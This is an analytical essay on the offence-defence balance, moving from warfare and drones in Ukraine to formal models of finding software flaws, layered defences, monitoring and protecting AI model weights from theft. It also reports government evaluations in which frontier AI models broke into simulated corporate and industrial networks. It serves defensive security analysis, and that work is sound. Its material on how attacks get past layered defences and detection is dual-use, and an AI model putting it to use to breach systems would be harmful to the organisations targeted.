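States choose whom to attack and when, so their win rate depends partly on how well they choose, and its fall may not reflect a long shift towards defence. Lindley and Schildkraut use the win rate to measure miscalculation, assuming that states start wars intending to win. They also find that states did not start fewer wars as their chances of winning fell. If defence was getting stronger, many governments either failed to notice, in which case the theory would not predict peace, or had reasons to fight anyway.

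### Drones and the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 renewed the argument about whether new weapons can shift the balance. Drones and other sensors let both armies watch the front closely. A commentator for War on the Rocks explains the dilemma this creates for an attacker. An army has to gather its forces to keep an offensive going, because small, scattered units risk being overrun, but gathering them makes them easier for the defender to find and hit.

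Good sensors do not always help the defender, though. The same commentator notes that American surveillance in Iraq found even small enemy formations at night and in sandstorms, so American forces could destroy them. In 2003 the United States was the invader. It also controlled the air, so it could act on what its sensors found in a way neither army in Ukraine can easily match.

Armies with broadly similar equipment have had very different results in Ukraine. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv and retook thousands of square kilometres within weeks. In the summer of 2023 its offensive in the south stalled against minefields and several layers of prepared defences. Drones were far more common by August 2024, but Ukraine still took hundreds of square kilometres of Russia's Kursk region within two weeks, because few troops were guarding the border.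 This fits Biddle's argument, which he applied to Ukraine in 2023, that the depth of a defence and the way troops use it matter more than any new weapon.

Earlier wars gave similar reasons for caution. In a 2022 article, *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues found that drones used in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh were vulnerable to air defences and electronic warfare and needed support from other forces. Those drones were mostly larger and fewer than the cheap ones later used at the front in Ukraine, so the findings may not fully apply there.

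The same kind of weapon can also favour attack or defence, depending on the target. Small drones have made it dangerous to move troops near the front, which helps the defender. But in June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in trucks, drove them deep into Russia and launched them at bombers parked on airfields. American officials estimated that the attack destroyed about ten aircraft, each worth far more than the drones that hit it.

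### Two balances between the same two states

A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct argues that it is a mistake to speak of a single balance even between two particular states. The essay criticises people who expect protective technologies, such as vaccines or software that finds security flaws, to make AI and biotechnology safe largely by themselves.

The author imagines a country of open plains, Countryland, that wants to seize half of its mountainous neighbour, Nationplace. Because of the mountains, Countryland must spend $3 for every $1 that Nationplace spends on defence, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, the balance might fall to 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to defend the whole country. A slightly better defence of half the country could therefore persuade Countryland to try to seize all of it.

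The balance changes again if Nationplace is the attacker. Countryland is exposed and Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so Nationplace needs to spend only $1 for every $6 that Countryland spends on defence. The balance is then 1:6. Multiplying the two gives what the author, following Glaser and Kaufmann, calls the compound balance:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below 1 means that both states lean towards attack, which is surprising when one of the two balances favours defence. Comparing what each state would pay helps explain why.

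- **Countryland:** If Nationplace spends $1 billion on defence, Countryland must spend $3 billion to overcome it. If Nationplace spends the same $1 billion on attack, Countryland must spend $6 billion to stop it. Countryland is at a disadvantage either way, but defending costs it twice as much as attacking.
- **Nationplace:** If Countryland spends $6 billion on attack, Nationplace can stop it with $2 billion. If Countryland spends $6 billion on defence, Nationplace can overcome it with $1 billion. Nationplace has the advantage either way, but it also gets twice as much from attacking.

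The compound balance shows why a state with poor defences may want to strike first, even against a well-defended neighbour, but it does not show that either state will attack. Invading Nationplace makes Countryland safer only if it removes the threat, and seizing half of Nationplace might leave the forces that threaten Countryland intact. A state content with its own land may prefer to pay for an expensive defence. The author accepts that who attacks first depends on the wider situation.

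Countryland then builds walls along its borders. These raise the cost of Nationplace's attack until the balance for that attack is 1:1, and the compound balance becomes 3:1. Both states now favour defence. But a third country, Stateground, has secretly stockpiled biological weapons and has not used them because the disease might spread to its own people. The walls would help keep the disease inside Countryland, so they make it safer for Stateground to attack.

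The author supposes that the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50. The geometric mean of the two compound balances, √(3 × 0.02), is about 1:4 for the system as a whole, so a successful defence against one neighbour has left Countryland in more danger overall. The author admits that nobody knows whether averaging is the right way to combine such balances. If one attack could destroy the country, the worst balance may matter far more than the average.

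An invented example can show that this kind of displacement is possible, but not how often it happens. This one also depends on a secret stockpile and walls that stop people from carrying a disease across the border. But displacement can happen without such unusual conditions. Germany went around the strongest French fortifications in 1940, and a burglar who finds a locked door may try a window. A defender who strengthens one target should therefore ask where the attacker will go next, and whether that target is worth more or less.

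The general lessons the essay draws from the older literature go too far. The author claims that this literature largely weighs against efforts to speed up defensive technology, and that peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation. Yet Jervis and Van Evera both expected a real advantage for defence to make war less likely. The better-supported conclusion is that a protective technology can help a great deal against one threat while doing nothing about another, or making it worse.

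### A tool for one contest

Blagden gives the balance a more modest role. States compete for political reasons, such as fear, ambition or ideology, and the balance affects whether a government that already has a reason to attack thinks it can succeed without unacceptable losses. It also affects how far the government tries to expand a war once it has begun. On this view, a strong defence can deter an attack without making the two states trust each other.

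Blagden shows that offensive realists, who dismiss the balance, rely on it in their own arguments. They say that oceans make it hard for great powers to conquer distant regions, that a chance of rapid victory with tanks can tempt a state to attack, and that nuclear powers keep looking for ways to destroy each other's weapons before launch. Each of these claims is about how hard an attack would be. Blagden examined theories partly because a study of wars alone would be biased, since in every war at least one side thought conditions were good enough to fight.

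This version of the theory cannot predict how peaceful an era will be, because it does not explain the motives for war. It can still help with narrower questions, such as whether Germany could have conquered Britain in 1940 with the forces it had. An analyst can list the two sides' forces, the land or sea between them and what would count as success, then estimate how much the attacker would need. The estimate may be wrong, but other people can check it.

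The theft of model weights is in some ways easier to analyse than a war, because success is all or nothing and the defender can at least try to list the ways a thief could get in. Biddle's objection still applies, because a company can buy excellent security equipment and use it carelessly. Displacement is also still a problem, because a thief who cannot reach the weights may steal the algorithmic insights instead, or try another company that guards a similar model less well.

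## When does defence gain as both sides spend more?

A wall along half a border gives much less than half the protection of a wall along all of it, because an invader can march through the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe use this example to show that a defender can sometimes improve the balance by spending more. France's fortifications in 1940 may be a real case. Cost was a significant reason why France did not extend them to cover the route through Belgium, so the defence might have done notably better if France and Germany had both had twice the resources.

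### Two measures of the balance

A contest success function, F(A, D), gives the result of a contest in which the attacker invests A and the defender invests D. In the formula that Bressler and colleagues use, mA / (mA + D), doubling both investments leaves the result unchanged because the twos cancel. Garfinkel and Dafoe study contests where doubling both changes the result.

They measure the balance in two ways. For the first, the ratio-for-success, they fix a level of success S* and find the least an attacker must invest to reach it:

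R(D) = D / (smallest A for which F(A, D) = S*)

The first measure is the ratio of the defender's spending to the amount the attacker needs to spend. If the defender has spent $8 million and the attacker needs $2 million, the ratio is 4. The second measure, success-from-a-ratio, is how well the attacker does when the two sides' relative spending is fixed. If both sides spend the same amount, D, it equals F(D, D). A higher value of either measure means an easier attack.

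Both measures can change as D grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call a rise offensive scaling and a fall defensive scaling. In OD-scaling, the measure rises at low levels of investment and falls at high ones, so growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

### Searching for flaws

One model of cyberattacks shows how defence can gain as both sides spend more. An attacker and a defender search the same software for flaws. If both find a flaw, the defender patches it and the attacker gains nothing from it. If only the attacker finds it, the attacker has a zero-day.

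Suppose the software has N flaws, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average. An attacker who spends A finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger than N, which is written min(N, A). The defender likewise finds min(N, D) and misses the rest, a share of (N − min(N, D)) / N. If the two sides search independently, this share is also the chance that the defender has missed any particular flaw the attacker has found. Multiplying the two gives:

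Expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

If the software has ten flaws and each side puts in two units of effort, the attacker finds two flaws. The defender has missed 80% of the total, so the attacker can expect 1.6 zero-days. The table shows the results for other levels of equal effort, and for software with only four flaws.

| Effort by each side | Expected zero-days with 10 flaws | Expected zero-days with 4 flaws |
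|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

With ten flaws, the attacker gains as both sides search more, until each reaches an effort of 5. Up to that point the two rarely find the same flaws, so more searching by both leaves the attacker with more flaws that the defender has missed. Beyond it the defender gains, because it has found so many flaws that the attacker increasingly finds the same ones.

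If the defender cuts the flaws from ten to four, for instance by removing programs that don't need to handle the weights, an effort of 5 is enough to leave the attacker nothing. This is the formal case for narrowing access, since it achieves the same result as doubling the effort to 10 and doesn't require the defender to outspend the attacker. Niels Provos, who has researched software flaws for thirty years, recommends something similar in *The Day After the Zero-Days* (2026). He thinks faster patching cannot keep up with AI-driven discovery, and would rather design systems so that whole classes of flaw stop mattering, which in the formula lowers N instead of raising D.

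Narrowing a system so that it has fewer flaws does little for a defender who barely searches for them. If each side spends one unit of effort, cutting the number of flaws from ten to four lowers the expected zero-days only from 0.9 to 0.75. Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws as defenders, so finding and fixing flaws does little to hinder attackers. The model gives the same result when flaws are plentiful. With 1,000 flaws and ten units of effort each, the attacker can expect 9.9 zero-days, against 10 if the defender had done nothing. Whether Rescorla's conclusion continues to hold depends on whether defenders can ever find nearly all the flaws.

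If a single flaw is enough to let a thief in, the contest becomes defence-dominant late and suddenly, because a defender who has found nearly all the flaws is still exposed. When each side has spent 9 units of effort, each has found nine of the ten flaws, so the attacker has a 90% chance of holding the one the defender missed. The ratio-for-success follows the same pattern. To expect one zero-day, an attacker needs 2 units of effort against a defender who has spent 5 units, 5 against one who has spent 8, and 10 against one who has spent 9. No amount is enough against a defender who has spent 10.

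Better tools can move both sides along this curve by making their effort more productive. If tools raise each side's effective effort from 1 to 5, the attacker's expected zero-days rise from 0.9 to 2.5. Doubling it again to 10 reduces them to zero. Similar tools may also find similar flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case, where equal efforts always find the same flaws, the attacker never gets a zero-day. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore regard the short-run effect of automated searching as ambiguous. In the long run, they expect it to favour defence if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

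### Holding a line

An invasion can follow the same pattern. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike and spreads its forces evenly along the front, while the attacker concentrates at a few points. To break through, the attacker needs several times the defender's force at that point (three times, by an old military rule of thumb). Crowding also limits how many troops either side can usefully put in one place.

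Suppose the front has ten points, an attacker needs twice the defender's force to break through, and no point can hold more than one unit of force from either side. The force that gets through at a point is then the attacker's force there minus twice the defender's. If each side has one unit in total, the defender spreads it evenly and the attacker puts all of it at one point, so 0.8 gets through. If each side has two units, the attacker strikes at two points and 1.2 gets through. With four units each, 0.8 gets through, and with five, none does. The defender then has half a unit at every point, so the attacker would need more than one unit at some point to break through, and the limit prevents that however many reinforcements it has.

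The Normandy landings of 1944 illustrate the earlier part of the curve, where larger forces on both sides help the attacker. The Allies misled Germany about where they would land, so Germany had to guard many beaches. The Allies still suffered several times as many casualties as the defenders, and Sword Beach became congested. Garfinkel and Dafoe think Germany could have defended every plausible beach more comfortably if both sides had had far more troops. A much more complex 1991 model by Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also shows larger forces helping the attacker at first and the defender later.

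The simple model treats every point on the front as equally easy to attack. This describes a company poorly, because an attacker may find one employee much easier to get past than any firewall.

### Four conditions, and a case that fails one

The two models have the same structure. There is a list of points where an attack could happen, and each side covers some of them with troops or with searching. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that OD-scaling follows if four conditions hold:

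- Local defence superiority: an attack achieves almost nothing at a point that the defender has covered as fully as possible.
- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender can cover every point that fully.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to have much better coverage than the defender at one point or more, and to gain something there.
- Aggregative success: the attack as a whole achieves almost nothing if it fails at every point, but something significant if it succeeds at one.

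At low investment the attacker finds a gap in the defences, and one gap is enough for some success, but at high investment no gaps are left. These conditions are sufficient for OD-scaling, but it can also occur when some of them fail.

Missile defence probably fails on saturation. Suppose an attacker fires A missiles at a warship, which fires D interceptors and divides them evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor has a probability P of destroying its target, and each missile that survives has a probability Q of hitting the ship. The expected number of hits is:

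Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If every surviving missile hits (Q = 1) and interceptors work 80% of the time (P = 0.8), ten missiles against ten interceptors yield two hits, and a hundred against a hundred yield twenty. More investment by both sides helps the attacker at every level, because each additional missile is another chance for the defence to fail. Using three interceptors per missile would reduce the hits from a hundred missiles to 0.8, but the defender would have to fire 300 interceptors.

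To reach saturation, the ship would have to surround itself with so many interceptors that nothing could pass, and the interceptors would probably get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more likely with defensive drones, though still far from certain, because drones can hover, coordinate and stop several attackers in turn.

Some attacks on a company, such as phishing, resemble missile attacks more than a search for software flaws. If employees recognise 80% of phishing emails, sending ten times as many will deceive ten times as many people. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave such attacks to later work, so their result for software flaws does not show that phishing will eventually favour the defender.

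### Adding layers

A company can put several defences in a row, so that an attacker who gets past one still faces the others. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) asks whether such layers could withstand huge numbers of AI attackers that each try something different. Today's worms and botnets repeat the same attack, so if one copy fails the rest usually fail too.

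Let p be the chance that an attempt gets past one layer, n the number of layers and k the number of attempts. If the layers fail independently, an attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᵏ

Suppose an attacker passes each layer one time in ten. With three layers, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, so a thousand attempts yield one expected success. With six layers, one expected success takes a million attempts, so the three extra layers offset a thousandfold increase in attempts. One expected success still means a 63% chance of at least one breach, but two further layers would reduce that to about 1%.

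Even weak layers can achieve this if there are enough of them. In one of Lohn's examples, ten layers that each fail 43% of the time have a one in a thousand chance of being breached in five attempts. About 16 more of these layers would offset a millionfold increase in attempts.

Defenders can also combine layers with narrowing, which means closing off routes to the target. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) considers an attacker with 100 separate routes to the same target. Each route has three layers, and the attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting past each layer. The chance that at least one route works is 9.5%. Closing 90 of the routes would reduce that chance to about 1%.

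But it matters which routes the company closes. In another invented example from the Cloud Security Alliance, a direct attack on a database succeeds one time in a billion, while stealing a developer's login through a personal computer succeeds about once in 2,200 attempts. Closing the direct route would barely change the overall risk.

### Attackers who learn

The results so far assume that attackers learn nothing from failure. Lohn also considers attackers who keep trying a layer until they break it, after which it stays broken for them. If each try has a one in ten chance, such an attacker fails an average of 27 times before getting past three layers and 54 times before getting past six. Doubling the layers only doubles the work for these attackers, whereas for attackers who don't learn, it raised the number of attempts from a thousand to a million.

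Monitoring restores much of the defender's advantage, because each attempt gives the defender a chance to notice the attacker, remove them and repair the damage. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. The chance that any attacker gets through all 15 layers is just under 5%. Detecting 10% of attempts would reduce that chance to roughly one in a hundred million. With detection still at 5%, doubling the number of attackers would raise it only to about 9%.

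This is a strong argument for monitoring access points as well as reducing their number. However, Lohn makes the generous assumption that a defender who catches an attacker can tell from the logs which defences were broken, and fix them all. If the defender misses one, the attacker can return with part of the work already done. On the other hand, Lohn leaves out a benefit to defenders, since a patch made in response to one attacker also stops others who were using the same flaw.

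The balance also depends on how fast each side acts. *Defense in Depth* (2019), an earlier paper by Lohn, describes a strategy in which layers only have to delay attackers until the defender finds them. Suppose the defender detects attackers at a steady rate, and an attacker has a 37% chance of getting through each layer undetected. If both sides become twice as fast, that chance stays the same, though attackers can make twice as many attempts in the same time. If only the attacker becomes twice as fast, the chance rises to 61% per layer, and an attack on ten layers becomes about 150 times as likely to succeed. Defenders can slow attackers down, for instance by limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions.

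### When layers fail together

Six layers stop all but one attempt in a million only if passing one layer doesn't make the next easier to pass. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand exploits a flaw common to all six, such as an administrator's account that controls every one of them. About 1,001 of a million attempts would then be expected to succeed, instead of one. A seventh layer under the same account would hardly change the total, because nearly all the successes come through the shared flaw.

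Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software more reliable by running several versions of a program. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review evidence that the versions cannot be assumed to fail independently. Using several versions improves reliability, but it is hard to work out by how much. In *Redundancy and diversity in security* (2004), Littlewood and Strigini argue that similar probabilistic reasoning applies to layers of security. A company therefore can't calculate its risk by multiplying the failure rates of its defences unless it has evidence that they fail independently.

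A defender can also gain by connecting the defences of different systems. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models a defender who must protect several systems and may be able to use signs of an attack on one to detect attacks on the others. In an invented example using the paper's formula, an undefended system has a 50% chance of being breached, and spending the whole security budget on it reduces this to 9%. If the defender divides the budget among ten systems that share nothing, each has a 34% chance of being breached. With a hundred systems the chance is 48%, almost the same as with no defence. If every system benefits fully from what the others detect, the chance for each stays at 9% however many systems share the budget.

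Information sharing is therefore a partial substitute for narrowing, but it may require a central monitoring system with access to everything. A flaw in that system could be a common flaw that defeats several layers at once.

Bono also gives a reason to doubt that more spending will keep helping the defender. In his model, attackers direct their effort against whatever defences they meet, so each increase in defence gives them more reason to invest in getting around it. The model has no fixed list of flaws for the defender to finish fixing, so defence never reaches saturation. Whether a company is closer to Bono's model or to Garfinkel and Dafoe's depends largely on whether it can shorten its own list of flaws and keep it from growing.

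### A monitored access point

Suppose a company allows access to its weights through only a few monitored points. Gap exploitation plainly holds at low investment, since a thief can use a flaw that nobody has fixed. Limiting the access points makes saturation more plausible because there is less to inspect. The other conditions, and saturation itself, depend on assumptions that often fail in real systems.

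One condition is that the set of possible attacks stays fixed. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study a defender who tests a system in rounds and repairs what it finds. If there are N possible attacks, each round has at least a probability ε of finding any given one, and repairs work and last, the defender eventually blocks them all, in at most N/ε rounds on average. If new attacks keep becoming possible, the defender still blocks each one eventually, but at any moment some attack remains open.

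Their formulas also show why narrowing the set of possible attacks should help, mostly by letting testers concentrate on those that are left. With 100 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, 185 rounds are enough for 99% confidence that testers have found them all. Cutting the number of attacks to ten reduces this only to 139 rounds at the same 5% chance. But if testers can use the time they save to examine each remaining attack ten times as thoroughly, raising the chance to 50%, 14 rounds are enough.

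When new flaws keep appearing, the defender has to fix them faster than they appear. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws as a queue that shrinks when defenders patch them or attackers exploit them. In one example, 100 new flaws appear in each period. Attackers exploit about 84 of them if defenders can patch only 10 per period, about 7 if they can patch 100, and 0.3 if they can patch 200. A company whose software changes slowly could keep the number of exploited flaws this low on a much smaller budget.

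A defender who speeds up as much as the attacker may still suffer more successful attacks. When Yun and colleagues quadruple the rates at which flaws appear, are patched and are attacked, the backlog stays the same but successful exploits rise from 2.06 to 8.24 per period. Attackers still exploit about 41% of flaws. For a company that would lose its weights permanently in a single theft, the number of successful exploits matters more than the share.

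The models also assume that the defender can search everywhere the attacker can, but Yun and colleagues observe that operators often don't know the full extent of their own attack surfaces. Suppose the software has 12 flaws, two of them on a forgotten server that the defender never checks. Until the defender finds that server, an attacker who searches everything ends up with two zero-days, however much the defender spends on the other ten flaws. Making an inventory of its systems may therefore help the defender more than further testing of the ones it already knows about.

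Insiders undermine local defence superiority. An engineer who needs to work with the weights has permission to get past some of the defences, and the company can't eliminate the risk of betrayal with a one-time fix. It can require a second person's approval. If one employee in a hundred would help a thief, and the two decide independently, both would help in only one pair in ten thousand. But their decisions may not be independent, because a thief could recruit both or threaten the manager who supervises them.

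Whether an attacker's successes add up depends on what the attacker wants. A thief needs a complete copy of the weights, but could collect it in small pieces through several access points without taking a suspicious amount through any one of them. To prevent this, the company has to limit the total amount of data leaving through all its access points combined. Unauthorised use is more like the missile case, because each stolen account gives the attacker more use of the model, and further attempts can keep producing stolen accounts.

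The formal case for narrowing applies less well to sabotage, because the flaw-finding formula includes the number of flaws but not how much damage each could do. A flaw in one site's cooling system could stop about a thirtieth of a company's work if the company has thirty data centres, but all of it if the company has only one.

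## Does attack have the advantage in cyberspace, and is AI changing that?

Many policymakers and security specialists believe that attackers have a built-in advantage in cyberspace, because an attacker needs only one success while the defender has to stop every attempt. The usual reply is that an intruder who gets in still has to find the target, gain the permissions needed to reach it and get the data out, and that a watchful defender can end the operation at any of those stages.

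Both claims can be true of the same attack. Suppose a company has 50 ways in, and an attacker has a 2% chance of getting through each. The attacker then has about a 64% chance of getting in. If the intruder must then complete six more steps, with an 80% chance of going unnoticed at each, the chance of getting in and finishing falls to about 17%. If nobody monitors the network, that chance stays at about 64%.

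### A small, closely watched target

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collects nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. He finds that scholars lean towards the view that offence has the advantage but have not reached a consensus. Published cost estimates do little to settle the question, because the highest for offensive operations is about a million times the lowest.

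Some of the arguments matter less for a company guarding model weights than for the economy as a whole. Attackers can choose their targets, which helps a criminal who can pick the weakest of ten thousand similar firms. But only a few companies hold the weights of the most advanced models, and each can assume it is a target. Defenders outnumber attackers, but this does little to help one company facing a foreign intelligence service.

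Other arguments for defence apply especially well to a small, well-funded target. Defenders control how their networks are designed, so the company can choose which machines hold the weights and rebuild the network around them. They can also monitor those networks, and unusual activity is easier to spot when a system has few legitimate users. Attacks take time, especially if the thief has to move terabytes of data. Lohn also lists resilience as a defensive advantage, but it can't undo a theft, though it helps a company recover from sabotage.

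Attackers keep several advantages even against such a target. They can choose when to strike, for example during a holiday, and whether to aim for theft, misuse or damage. Defenders need reliable systems, so a company may hesitate to install a security update that could interrupt an expensive training run. It also depends on other companies' operating systems and network equipment, whose flaws it can't always fix itself.

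### Stuxnet and the cost of physical damage

Rebecca Slayton, who studies science and technology at Cornell University, thinks it makes no sense to ask who has the advantage in cyberspace as a whole. In the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), she subtracts each side's costs from its benefits in a particular operation and compares the results. The outcome depends on what the attacker is trying to do, how skilled the two organisations are and how much each side values the goal.

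Slayton accepts that complexity helps attackers, because a larger system contains more flaws for them to find first. But well-run organisations can reduce this advantage by checking software for common errors before releasing it, scanning continually for flaws and installing updates promptly. They also have full access to their own systems, while an attacker sees only part of them. Slayton attributes most past failures of cyber defence to poor management, and most successful attacks to their relatively simple goals.

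Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to damage Iran's uranium centrifuges. The attackers had to understand Iran's enrichment process as well as its computers. Engineers often pass on such knowledge in person rather than in writing, so obtaining it required human spies, which was expensive and risky. Slayton concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and that it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months.

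This is good evidence that precise physical sabotage is expensive, but weaker evidence that defence was cheaper than attack. Comparing the two costs requires an estimate of what Iran would have had to spend to stop the attack, because what it did spend failed to stop it. Slayton also finds that both sides valued the nuclear programme far more than they spent attacking or defending it, so the high cost did not deter the attackers.

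By her reasoning, stealing weights should usually be easier than causing precise damage to a data centre. Copying a file is a digital task, whereas damaging chips through their cooling or power systems requires knowledge of the equipment at that site. But a saboteur who only wants to interrupt work for a day may need much less knowledge than the makers of Stuxnet did.

### Does technology move the balance at all?

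Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, doubts that even large technical changes shift the offence-defence balance much. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet cyberattacks have neither disappeared nor overwhelmed the internet economy. He also finds almost no long-run trend in the share of people killed in war between 1400 and 2013, although weapons changed greatly. His tentative explanation is that attackers also have to defend themselves. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and hackers have to secure their own computers, so a technology that makes attack easier also makes the attacker more vulnerable.

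One objection is that deaths and losses don't measure the balance directly. If attacks become cheaper, companies can respond by spending more on security, and losses may remain steady even though defence has become more expensive. Castles and cannon clearly changed the cost of an attack, whatever happened to the overall death rate in war. A stable average for states can also hide a change for individuals. Explosives and rapid-fire guns, for example, have greatly increased the number of people one attacker can kill.

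Tabarrok's explanation also works less well for stolen weights than for conquered land. A thief can use a copied model without holding territory, and needs to protect the copy only if it matters whether others take it too. Tabarrok's evidence is a good reason to doubt that one invention will give either side a permanent victory. It is less informative about the first few years after a change, before defenders have adjusted, and a company can permanently lose exclusive control of its weights in that time.

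### AI models against simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well AI models can attack simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company's network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 steps.

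A newer version of Mythos Preview doubled that success rate the following month, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. It also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had beaten. AI may therefore be making physical sabotage cheaper. But a simulation can't reproduce all the unwritten knowledge of engineers at a real plant, and the need for that knowledge made Stuxnet so expensive.

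The Last Ones was a fairly easy target. AISI had planted a route for attackers to find, nobody was defending the network, and the models faced no penalty for triggering alarms. AISI then spent five months preparing a harder range called Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that security experts reviewed the design and that nobody deliberately left a way through. Two OpenAI models still succeeded in every run they completed.

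| Results published in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs | Defences during the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| May | The Last Ones | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | No active defenders |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
| May | Cooling Tower | Newer Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | No active defenders |
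| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Automated protection, no security team |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | Automated protection, no security team |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | Automated protection, no security team |

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 for a successful run, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. These prices cover only using the model. A full cost comparison would also have to include developing the model and, for a real attacker, getting into the network and avoiding the safeguards that AISI had switched off.

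A setup error also gave the models a head start. They had no login details, but they could reach internal systems that AISI had meant to block. Mathur points out in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that breaking into a network is different from starting inside it. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), cautioned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. They also do not show that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports that he thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British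 cybersecurity test* reports that AISI believes the models can probably do more than the test revealed.

OpenAI had already classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity in September, the first of its models to reach that level. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical if it can either find and develop working zero-day attacks of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes closest to testing the second condition. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI's researchers thought the findings supported the Critical classification for both Astra models.

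The security company Irregular reached a more qualified result when it tested GPT-6 Astra in September. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. The two evaluations may not conflict, since "hardened" has no fixed meaning and Zero Energy had no security team.

In Irregular's tests, models also seem to have improved faster at breaking in than at avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52% on avoiding detection, up from 51%. If that pattern holds in real networks, monitoring will remain useful even as software barriers become easier to break. However, this is only one set of tests, and a thief who finishes before anyone responds doesn't need to avoid detection.

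Defenders may not have long to prepare for better models. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, although AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a new trend.

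### Finding the flaws first

Defenders can use the same models to search their own systems for flaws. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, used AI to scan more than 130 of its products and found 75 problems. It published 26 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws, compared with its usual fewer than five a month. CyberScoop reports that the company had fixed all the important flaws in the online services it ran itself and had patches ready for every product its customers ran.

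Government bodies have had similar results. AISI ran several models against its own systems, and each model found something worth fixing. Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, said government teams were finding flaws that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, according to Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*. AISI and the NCSC argue in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* that AI can also help defenders detect and respond to intruders, and that organisations which prepare now can keep an advantage.

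Whether this leaves defenders better off depends on how many flaws remain. In the flaw-finding model, more searching by both sides starts to help the defender once each has found half the flaws. Nobody knows how many flaws a large real program contains, but the overlap between separate searches gives a rough estimate. Suppose two independent searches each find 50 flaws. If only 5 flaws turn up in both, each search has probably found about a tenth of the total, which suggests around 500 flaws. If 45 turn up in both, the total is probably about 56, and few remain.

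A company could make this estimate by running two different AI models on its own software. It should treat the result as a low estimate of the total number of flaws, because models with similar training may find and miss the same ones.

The available evidence suggests that, for most software, more searching still helps attackers. A new tool uncovered a large backlog of problems in products from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, so its earlier searches had probably missed many. In a simulation, both Astra models also kept finding routes through a network that experts had reviewed. But one company's scan and one small simulation can't establish where the average organisation stands.

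Zero Energy is also a poor test of what happens when attackers and defenders improve together, because the network had no AI responding to intruders. It mainly shows the danger of giving attackers a better tool while defenders rely on fixed protections. In the Palo Alto Networks case, by contrast, the defender uses the tool first and removes flaws before attackers can exploit them. A fair test would give both sides comparable models and budgets, and let the defender search the network before the attack and respond during it.

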